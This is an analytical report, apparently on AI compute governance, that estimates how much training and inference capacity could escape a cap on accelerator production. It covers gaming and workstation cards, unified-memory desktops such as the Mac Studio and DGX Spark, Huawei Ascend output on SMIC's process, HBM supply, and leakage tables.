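The same dies would provide much more compute if Nvidia sold them as workstation cards. The RTX PRO 6000 doesn't have the RTX 5090's limit on training speed, so 2.2 million of them would provide 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 55%, though they would still lack NVLink. A cap that exempted both gaming and workstation cards would therefore give Nvidia an obvious use for the spare wafers.

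Memory supply should not prevent this substitution. Two million H100s use 160 million gigabytes of HBM, while 2.2 million RTX 5090s would need only about 70 million gigabytes of graphics memory. The workstation cards would need about 210 million gigabytes, but memory makers can produce more graphics memory than HBM with the same factory capacity.

The companies that assemble the cards might be a weaker part of the supply chain. Zotac's Korean branch, which sells gaming cards, warned in 2026 that the shortage threatened the survival of card makers and distributors, according to Gizmodo. If many of them closed before a cap began, Nvidia would need time to replace them. Gamers would also compete with AI buyers for the new cards, especially if prices fell back towards $2,000.

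## Benchmark evidence: Apple and other unified-memory computers running models locally

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model from 2026, takes up about 185 gigabytes of memory when running, even at roughly 2 bits per parameter. Holding it would take six RTX 5090s, which together cost about $40,000 at the November price. One Apple Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory, which costs about $12,300, can run it.

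A gaming card can reach the computer's main memory only over PCIe, which is far slower than the card's own memory. In a unified-memory computer, a model can fill most of the shared pool. The pool is usually made of low-power memory chips like those in phones. They cost less per gigabyte than HBM but supply data more slowly.

### Machines and prices

Apple (2026) announced new versions of the Mac Studio in August, with either the M5 Max chip or the M5 Ultra, which joins two M5 Max chips. Nvidia's DGX Spark uses the GB10 chip, and Dell sells a nearly identical machine. Several makers sell small desktops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip.

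The Macs' starting prices in the table come from Cult of Mac, and the price of the 256-gigabyte model comes from Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*.

| Machine | Price | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Peak at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s, estimated for desktops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | From $2,499 | Up to 128 | 614 | 60 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | From $5,499; $12,299 with 256GB | Up to 512 | 1,200 | 120 |
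| DGX Spark | $4,699 | 128 | 273 | 125 |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | – | 128 | 273 | 60 |
| RTX 5090, for comparison | $6,599 | 32 | 1,800 | 210 |
| H100, for comparison | $25,860 | 80 | 3,350 | 990 |

Apple doesn't publish FLOP/s figures. The estimate for the M5 Ultra is its predecessor the M3 Ultra's speed, about 26 trillion FLOP/s, multiplied by the 4.5-fold increase that Apple (2026) advertises. Nvidia's advertised figure for the DGX Spark, 1,000 trillion, assumes 4-bit numbers and sparsity, so the comparable speed is an eighth of that. JLW Newsletter's *Hardware Showdown* puts the computing power of two DGX Sparks at 77 times that of an M3 Ultra, but at equal precision the ratio is about 10.

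### Measured speeds on one machine

Hobbyists and reviewers ran most of the tests available for 2026 models. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026) is one of several listings of results uploaded by users of oMLX, a program for running models on Macs. oMLX's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-5bit* gives results for an older chip. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) tested the M5 Max, and the data set *local ai registry* has a result for the DGX Spark. All the speeds below are for a single user.

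| Model | Precision | Machine | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | About 2 bits | M5 Ultra | 466–2,051 | 28–114 | RigBase |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | 6 bits | M5 Ultra | 4,100 | 97 | RigBase |
| Tencent Hy4 Flash | 4 bits | M5 Ultra | 2,600 | 52–56 | RigBase |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 8 bits | M5 Max | 754–1,887 | 48–79 | Hardware Corner |
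| Qwen3.5-122B | 5 bits | M3 Ultra | 624–698 | 48–50 | oMLX |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 bits | DGX Spark | – | 47 | *local ai registry* |

The three M5 Ultra tests used multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a read of the parameters, so generation is faster when the text is more predictable. That probably explains why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash generated 28 tokens per second in one test and 114 in another.

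Sparse models made these speeds possible. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* explains that a dense model with 70 billion parameters requires reading about 40 gigabytes per token at 4 bits, which held Apple's M4 Max to 8–12 tokens per second. The article also reports that the best open model that runs on a laptop scored 10 in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026 on an index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Better models can therefore make existing desktops more useful without adding any FLOP/s.

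Among the smaller machines, memory bandwidth largely determines decode speed. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* found that AMD's machine and the DGX Spark decoded at about the same speed, while a Mac Studio was much faster than both. But Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* showed that a machine with faster decoding can still take longer to finish a task. The M4 Max has twice the DGX Spark's bandwidth and generated answers faster, yet a GB10 machine finished a test workload sooner and used less energy because it processed the prompts much faster.

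### Several machines linked together

The largest open models need more memory than most single desktops have. A Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra and 512 gigabytes of memory ran GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, at up to 17 tokens per second, according to MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS*. The larger Kimi K3 ran at only 3 tokens per second.

Owners can also connect several Macs with Thunderbolt 5 cables and split each layer of a model between them. The Macs must then exchange data at every layer, so the delay before each transfer matters as much as the speed of the cable. In December 2025 Apple added RDMA, which lets one machine read another's memory directly. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) reports that RDMA cut the delay from 300 microseconds to under 50. For a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, that would reduce the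 total delay per token from 36 milliseconds to under 6.

Apple lent Geerling four M3 Ultra machines, together worth just under $40,000, with a combined 1.5 terabytes of memory. Using exo, an open-source program that supports RDMA, they ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, at about 30 tokens per second. In October 2026, Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reported over 36 tokens per second from four M5 Ultra machines running Muse Spark Open. KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), a Korean report on the test, gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters.

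Linking machines makes it possible to run larger models, but it is an inefficient way to serve more users. On Qwen3 235B, which fits on one machine, Geerling's four-Mac cluster reached 32 tokens per second. A single Mac reached 20.4, according to AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost from new RDMA*. Four separate Macs, each running its own copy of the model for a different user, would have produced about 82 tokens per second in total.

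Geerling could connect at most four Macs, because Thunderbolt 5 switches don't seem to exist and every machine needs a cable to every other. The links carried 50–60 gigabits per second, or about 7 gigabytes per second, less than a quarter of what an RTX 4090 gets over PCIe. The software, some of it still in testing, also crashed often. Links between AMD's machines were even slower. In *I clustered four Framework Mainboards to test huge LLMs*, Geerling got only 10 gigabits per second.

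Another approach is to run each stage of inference on the machine that suits it. Willison reports in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that EXO Labs, the company behind exo, connected a DGX Spark to an M3 Ultra and sped up a small model with an 8,192-token prompt by a factor of 2.8. Large data centres similarly use separate chips for prefill and decode.

### One desktop and one H100

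The table below compares hardware on Llama 3 8B at 16-bit precision, using the same decode formula as for gaming cards earlier. The H100's price includes an extra 30% for its server, and the 256-gigabyte Mac Studio is assumed to draw 300 watts.

| Llama 3 8B, decode ceiling | M5 Ultra, 1 user | M5 Ultra, 80 users | H100, 119 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 73 | 1,620 | 5,000 |
| Tokens per second per $1,000 | 6 | 132 | 149 |
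| Tokens per second per watt | 0.24 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

A Mac that serves only its owner produces about a seventieth as many tokens as a fully loaded H100, and a twenty-fifth as many per dollar. With 80 users, it would produce nearly as many tokens per dollar as the H100 and slightly more per watt, because the two machines have about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

In practice the Mac would fall well short of that, mainly because it has to process 80 users' prompts with an eighth of the H100's arithmetic speed. In RigBase's listing, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 7 seconds to process a prompt of 8,192 tokens. If every prompt were that long and every answer 512 tokens, the machine could generate at most 73 tokens per second, however many people shared it. Reusing the work done on earlier text would help, since AI agents often send the same long context again.

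Sparse models also gain less from batching. On the M3 Ultra, adding a second user raised total output on Qwen3.5-122B by only 49%, from 49.6 to 73.7 tokens per second, and cut each user's speed by a quarter.

The best comparison for very large models is with the H100 costs for DeepSeek-R1 given earlier. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, slightly more than Kimi K2 Thinking. Geerling's four Macs drew less than 250 watts each and would cost about $1.33 an hour over four years, including electricity and hosting.

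| System | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Four M3 Ultra Macs, one user, never idle | $12 |
| Eight H100s, about 16 users | $21 |
| 96 H100s, busy cluster | $0.26 |

The Macs cost less per token than a single H100 server but nearly 50 times as much as the busy cluster. Using them only eight hours a day would raise the cost to about $33. A cap that doubled or tripled the price of H100s would therefore give a small office a reason to buy desktops, but a large AI company almost none.

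Many owners buy these machines for reasons other than cost. In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) mentions privacy and the appeal of the technology, and concedes that the price would pay for several years of Anthropic's most expensive subscription. People with those motives would buy a Mac with or without a cap, so their machines count as uncovered capacity but not as leakage.

The new Macs are much better value for training than the M3 Ultra in the earlier cost comparison. If the $5,499 version has 64 of the M5 Ultra's 80 graphics cores, 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations would cost about $2.10 instead of $7.17. The B200's price would have to quadruple to match that. But a group of four machines is far too small for frontier pretraining. Raschka writes in *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development* that even the DGX Spark, which runs Nvidia's standard software, is "not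 a replacement" for A100s or H100s in large-scale training. Raschka uses it for prototypes and small runs.

### Annual sales and the memory shortage

Apple, Nvidia and AMD do not publish sales of these models, so the figures below are assumptions. They imply revenue of roughly $1.8 billion for Apple, about 6% of its annual Mac revenue.

| Machine | Assumed annual sales | Arithmetic, in H100-equivalents | Bandwidth, in H100s' worth | Memory, in H100s' worth |
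|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Ultra, 256GB | 100,000 | 12,000 | 36,000 | 320,000 |
| M5 Max, 128GB | 200,000 | 12,000 | 37,000 | 320,000 |
| DGX Spark and similar | 200,000 | 25,000 | 16,000 | 320,000 |
| Ryzen AI Max, 128GB | 200,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 | 320,000 |
| Total | 700,000 | 61,000 | 105,000 | 1,280,000 |

A year's sales of these computers would have as much memory as 1.3 million H100s but only as much computing power as 61,000. That computing power is about 0.4% of the total for the AI chips JPMorgan expects will ship in 2026, even if each of those chips is only as fast as an H100.

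Usable capacity is smaller still, because personal computers are idle most of the time. If half of the buyers run AI models and keep their machines busy 10% of the time, a year's sales add about 3,000 H100-equivalents. If a cap led those owners to rent out their machines and keep them busy 70% of the time, the total would be 21,000. At that usage rate, five times the assumed sales would add only about 107,000.

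In 2026 the supply of memory limited sales. Apple stopped offering the Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes in March, and by April buyers faced what MacRumors called extreme shipping delays. When the M5 Ultra arrived in September, it had at most 256 gigabytes, and the larger version was promised for late October. In November buyers still had to wait 13 to 15 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*. Nvidia raised the DGX Spark's price from $3,999 to $4,699, which JLW Newsletter attributes to scarce memory. It also introduced a cheaper version with half the memory, which therefore lacks the large capacity that sets these computers apart from gaming cards.

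A cap on accelerators would ease this shortage by freeing memory production. Two million H100s contain 160 million gigabytes of HBM, as much memory as 625,000 Mac Studios with 256 gigabytes each. Those Macs would replace about 4% of the H100s' arithmetic speed and 11% of their memory bandwidth. If the same factories could make three times as many gigabytes of desktop memory as of HBM (an illustrative figure), the shares would rise to 11% and 34%, provided Apple could get enough processors.

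Those processors are made in some of the world's most advanced factories. *Apple's Mac Studio is Being Refreshed With M5 Ultra and M5 Max* (Giret, 2026) describes the M5 Ultra as a 3-nanometre chip, and Apple's newer M6, used in the Mac mini, is made on a 2-nanometre process. Both processes are more advanced than the 5-nanometre one used for the H100. The GB10 in the DGX Spark has the same Blackwell architecture as the B200. A limit on leading-edge production would therefore cover these desktops unless it exempted consumer products.

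## Production estimates: Huawei Ascend chips on SMIC's 7-nanometre process

Unlike gaming cards and desktops, Huawei's Ascend accelerators depend less and less on the leading-edge factories that make capped chips, because SMIC now makes most of their processors in China. Huawei links the accelerators into large clusters meant for training as well as inference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with the combined arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s.

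### Printing fine circuits with DUV light

In one exposure, a DUV machine can print lines as close as about 80 nanometres apart, centre to centre. The finest wires on a 7-nanometre-class chip are about 40 nanometres apart, so SMIC has to pattern these layers in stages. It can print every second line, etch the pattern, coat the wafer again, and print the missing lines in the gaps. Alternatively, it can print a line, deposit a thin film along both sides, and remove the original, leaving two narrower lines. An EUV machine can print the same layer in a single exposure.

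Repeated patterning slows production, because a DUV machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour completes only 50 an hour when a layer needs four exposures. The patterns also have to line up to within a few nanometres, and every extra round of coating, printing and etching can add defects.

SMIC's circuits are still less dense than TSMC's. Epoch AI gives 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, and 224 million for TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20%. Epoch AI expects TSMC's circuits to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, because China probably won't have advanced lithography machines of its own before then.

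Defects are most costly on large dies. If they fall at random, the share of dies that work is:

yield = e<sup>−*DA*</sup>

Here *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate.

This probably explains why Huawei shrank its dies in 2026. The Ascend 910C of 2025 has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. The table uses the phone chip's defect rate for both chips.

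| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Finished chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 6 | 13 |

The 70% yield is hypothetical, since SMIC does not publish its yields. Huawei can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest, so actual output per wafer is probably higher.

### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what SMIC can produce, because TSMC made many of the dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought the wafers, worth about $500 million, through another company.

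Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips were Ascend 910Bs, which have one die, and 653,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, which have two. The two years' chips therefore contained about 2 million dies together, and TSMC's dies alone could have been enough for all of them. SMIC also made some dies while it expanded. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026.

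### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI builds its estimate from the memory available to Huawei, one source at a time.

The largest source of HBM is a stockpile that Chinese companies built up before US controls on HBM took full effect at the end of 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, they bought about 13 million stacks, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the total, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used about 7.6 million, counting those lost when packaging failed. A 910C needs eight stacks, so if a fifth of packages fail, the remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips.

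The Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC supply the HBM for 240,000 newer chips, called Ascend 950DTs, and HBM smuggled in 2026 goes into 80,000 more. The remaining 750,000 chips are Ascend 950PRs, which use no HBM. The bandwidth column below is based on each chip's specifications.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth, in H100s' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
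| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 | 410,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 285,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | – | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 1.15 million |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be just under 4% of that, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the model. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative, but they make up only a small part of the total.

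### Memory as the limit

SMIC could have supplied far more processors than Huawei had memory for. At the yields calculated above, SMIC would have needed about 8,600 wafers a month to make the dies for all 1.5 million chips without any from TSMC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity at seven nanometres and below to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs that year with unlimited HBM.

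Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR around this shortage. It has the same processor as the 950DT, but its 128 gigabytes of memory supply only 1.6 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei sells it for prefill, the stage of inference where slow memory matters least. Epoch AI thinks the memory resembles the low-power kind used in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM.

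Prices reflect how scarce fast memory is. In September the 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000), while Huawei was quoting over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Buyers would pay about three times as much for the same processor with better memory. At $37,000 instead of the $20,000 assumed earlier, the 950DT's cost per 10<sup>18</sup> useful training operations rises from $1.91 to about $3.10.

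The 950PR might also be able to do pretraining, though no published test shows whether it can. If it reaches 500 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, as the earlier cost comparison assumed for the 950DT, it needs about 310 operations per byte of memory traffic to use its full compute, close to the H100's 295. With fast enough links, it would be much like the hypothetical accelerator without HBM that could handle pretraining but not decode.

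### Why the forecasts differ

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless it smuggled in more HBM. They expected Chinese HBM to suffice for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is close to theirs, at 240,000, although its total is 1.5 million.

Half of Epoch AI's total comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had rejected such memory as unsuitable for leading models that rely on reinforcement learning or large-scale inference. They may be right about what chips with slower memory can do, but Huawei still made them. Most of the remaining gap between the two estimates comes from the HBM stockpile, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by the end of 2025.

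Later reports are more consistent with Epoch AI's total than with its mix of chips. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units in 2026. But in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 2026) reports that CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation, by the end of the year. Only 20–30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix, and in testing the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

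If the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM were delayed until 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may already exist, because Downing also reports that Huawei is shipping HBM without naming its source.

### Cambricon and smaller makers

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing capacity that Chinese companies produce. On that basis, Chinese companies would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total in 2026.

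Cambricon is the best known of the others. Its next chip, the 690, has 196 gigabytes of HBM and exceeds 700 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, according to a brokerage note quoted in 华尔街见闻's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026), a Chinese news report. That would make it faster than the Ascend 950. According to the note, mass production began in early 2026, although Cambricon had not formally launched the chip by September. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) reports that Cambricon depends on the same scarce memory as Huawei, and that its sales fell short of expectations in the third quarter as chip supply tightened.

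### Expected output in 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That estimate counts only chips with Chinese HBM, so it is not directly comparable with the 880,000 figure. Chips with Chinese HBM provide just 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, which implies eightfold growth by 2028 in the production Huawei can sustain without foreign memory. Any successors to the 950PR would add to the 2028 total.

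The growth depends on how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which Epoch AI takes from SemiAnalysis forecasts of 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become a finished Ascend and that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as rivals grow. By 2028 Huawei would be shipping memory bandwidth equal to that of 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2% of Nvidia's.

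In Epoch AI's rough scenario for 2030, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents if China produced 2 million memory wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM. The scenario assumes a chip with no published specifications, and Epoch AI calls the wafer figure optimistic. But even a third of that output would be several times what Huawei makes now, so a cap meant to last a decade could not rely on the shortage of 2026.

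### Ascend chips in use

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. It provides about 300 H100-equivalents, compared with about 160 for an Nvidia rack of 72 B200s. Every chip can send 400 gigabytes per second to any other, even when all are sending at once. In September, Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but it did not say how many chips each contained (AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026)). If all were CloudMatrix 384s, they would contain at least 384,000 chips.

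Ascend chips have a mixed record in training. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. The run took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than 20 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Huawei also reported 30% utilization when training a sparse model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 chips, the same rate used for Ascend in the earlier cost comparison.

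DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend also delayed its next model, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei has completed large training runs on the hardware, but DeepSeek's failure suggests that other companies could not yet count on doing the same in 2025. The Ascend 950 should be easier to program because it supports the style of programming that Nvidia's software uses.

### Can large systems make up for weak chips?

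Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large linked systems. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, is designed to connect 8,192 chips. This could suit sparse models whose experts are on different chips, because the messages between experts are tiny and the speed of each link matters less. Chinese developers also have strong reasons to improve Huawei's software, because they cannot get enough Nvidia chips.

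A SuperPoD's links are less uniform than a CloudMatrix's, though. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. A chip can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, but data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much any congestion slows real work.

Linking chips into larger systems also doesn't increase the supply. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in Epoch AI's model would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. When Huawei announced the system, it also promised a cluster of more than 500,000 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025), which is more 950DTs than Huawei can make in 2026. The SuperPoD's successor, the Atlas 960, was supposed to connect 15,488 chips, but 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese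 news report, gives the number as 4,096 and quotes experts who blame limited production and scarce HBM. The smaller number may refer to a different version.

Huawei cannot match Nvidia by building larger systems, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. But a government worried about one dangerous training run needs to compare Huawei's output with the number of chips that run would take. A 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 55,000 Ascend 910Cs at 30% utilization, compared with about 250,000 RTX 5090s, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026. Huawei also already has links and software designed for such runs, so Ascend chips are a much more realistic way to train a frontier model outside a cap than gaming cards.

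### How output would respond to a cap

If a cap covered SMIC, as it would under the 28-nanometre threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues, it would limit Ascend production directly. If the cap excluded SMIC, the leakage would be the additional Ascend chips produced in response to higher prices or cheaper parts.

Events in 2026 suggest that higher prices would lead to few extra chips at first. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller makers raised prices by 20–50% within two months, but Reuters found that they were still struggling to increase production. Iluvatar CoreX, one of the smaller makers, doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance partly by supplying chips it had reserved for its own use, and those chips did not add to the total supply.

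High prices would have more effect over several years. An early sign is that CXMT is willing to sell HBM3E even though its yields are so poor that it needs two to three and a half times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working chips. Epoch AI's model uses forecasts that CXMT will devote 20% of its memory wafers to HBM in 2028. If a cap raised that share to 30% and nothing else changed, Huawei's output would rise from 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million that year, so a cap that held Nvidia to its 2026 output would remove about 75 million. The extra Ascends would replace less than 1% of that. CXMT would also need more equipment for stacking memory, and export controls restrict some of it.

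Production of chips without HBM could increase faster. Another million 950PRs would add about 500,000 H100-equivalents and use only about 3,300 SMIC wafers a month at the yields above. They would need 128 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, which phone and computer makers also want.

Foreign HBM could matter far more than either. A cap on Nvidia's chips would leave SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron with HBM that their main customers no longer needed. Chinese buyers currently pay several times the normal price on the grey market, and the surplus would make smuggling cheaper and easier unless governments enforced the HBM controls more strictly. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, a quantity it considers implausible today, output would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents. The extra 10 million would replace about 13% of the capacity removed in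 the same example.

SMIC's wafer capacity would then become the limit. Epoch AI expects the 2027 Ascend to use the same process as the 950, so its extra speed has to come mostly from more silicon. At the yields above, 11 million H100-equivalents would take about 72,000 wafers a month, nearly all of the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2027.

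## Adding up the substitutes: how much training and inference capacity

A cap that halved Nvidia's 2026 output would remove 11.5 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's expected output of 880,000 is about 8% of that, but Huawei would make those chips even without the cap, so they are uncovered capacity, not leakage. If higher prices led Huawei to make 10% more, the leakage would be 88,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.8% of the capacity removed.

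### The world's stock of AI computing

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only 12–16 million were running, because data centres take months to install new chips. The total had tripled during the year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year.

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's market share gives a similar estimate. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia at 65.5% of the capacity shipped by the five largest makers in the last quarter of 2025. At that share, Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents for 2026 would imply a total of 35 million.

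The calculations below assume world output of 34 million in 2026 and a stock of 54 million at the end of the year. Around 11 million of that stock would have been sold in the last quarter and might not be running yet. If the stock instead grew 3.3-fold, the average rate since 2022 that Emberson reports, it would reach 66 million.

These are nominal capacity figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit precision, which for most chips gives the same ratio to an H100 as 16-bit precision does. It doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, and it leaves out gaming cards.

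A cap would have to cover companies other than Nvidia as well. Google's TPU accelerators are the next largest source, and their supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year. The cases below assume a cap on every maker outside China. Together, these makers produce about 33 million H100-equivalents.

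### Capacity in each kind of substitute

The next table combines the earlier estimates. It gives inference capacity in H100 equivalents, based on memory bandwidth. Training capacity is based on arithmetic speed, adjusted for how far each chip's utilization falls below the 40% of an ordinary cluster.

| Substitute | Paper capacity (H100-equivalents) | Share usable for AI | Inference (H100s' worth) | Large training runs (H100-equivalents) |
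|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older data-centre chips, V100 to H200 | 4.5 million | Nearly all, and already in use | 5.9 million | 4.5 million |
| Gaming cards, including memory-modified ones | 950,000 | 40% of cards, 70% of the time | 630,000 | 160,000 |
| Unified-memory desktops, one year's sales | 61,000 | Half of machines, 70% of the time | 37,000 | 0 |
| Chinese accelerators, one year's output | 1.1 million | All | 1.4 million | 540,000 |
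| RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, 2027 | 900,000 | All | 1.6 million | 540,000 |
| Total | 7.5 million | – | 9.6 million | 5.7 million |

The 54 million already includes the older chips. Their number in the earlier section was an assumption, but it is close to CNAS's figure of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025, about 2 million of them H200s.

The workstation row uses the 3 million cards Nvidia expects to be able to make in 2027, each at the export limit of 30% of an H100. It assumes they have the memory bandwidth of an RTX PRO 6000 and the 24% utilization that Pluralis measured over the internet. A buyer who put them in one building with a good network would get higher utilization. The Chinese training figure leaves out the Ascend 950PR, which may not be able to do pretraining. Including it would raise the figure to about 830,000.

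Excluding older data-centre chips, these substitutes could together supply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for large training runs, or 2% of the existing stock.

### Leakage in the first year

Most of the capacity in that table would be doing AI work even without a cap. The next table counts only the capacity that a cap at half of 2026 output would add in its first year.

| Source of leakage | Training, low | Training, middle | Training, high | Inference, middle |
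|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chips kept longer | 45,000 | 230,000 | 360,000 | 300,000 |
| Gaming cards bought from players | 16,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 | 310,000 |
| Extra workstation cards | 0 | 540,000 | 2 million | 1.6 million |
| Desktops rented out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Extra Chinese accelerators | 0 | 70,000 | 380,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 920,000 | 3.1 million | 2.3 million |

The assumptions behind each row are as follows:

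- **Older chips.** The retirement assumptions are the same as before, with a failure rate of 9% in the low case, 5% in the middle and 2% in the high one.
- **Gaming cards.** Players sell a quarter of the cards not already used for AI. In the low case the stock is half as large and they sell a tenth, and in the high case it is twice as large and they sell half.
- **Workstation cards.** In the middle case, Nvidia uses freed wafers to make another 3 million cards, enough to fill the rest of the Chinese orders. In the high case, it turns all its freed wafers into about 6.4 million cards as fast as the RTX PRO 6000. In the low case, the cap covers workstation cards too.
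- **Chinese accelerators.** Huawei makes 10% more chips in the middle case and a million more 950PRs in the high case, which assumes that they can do pretraining.

The cap would remove 16.5 million H100-equivalents, so the leakage rate for training would be 0.4% in the low estimate, 6% in the middle one and 19% in the high one. If the cap also covered workstation cards, the middle estimate would fall to about 2%, a larger drop than any other single change in the table would produce.

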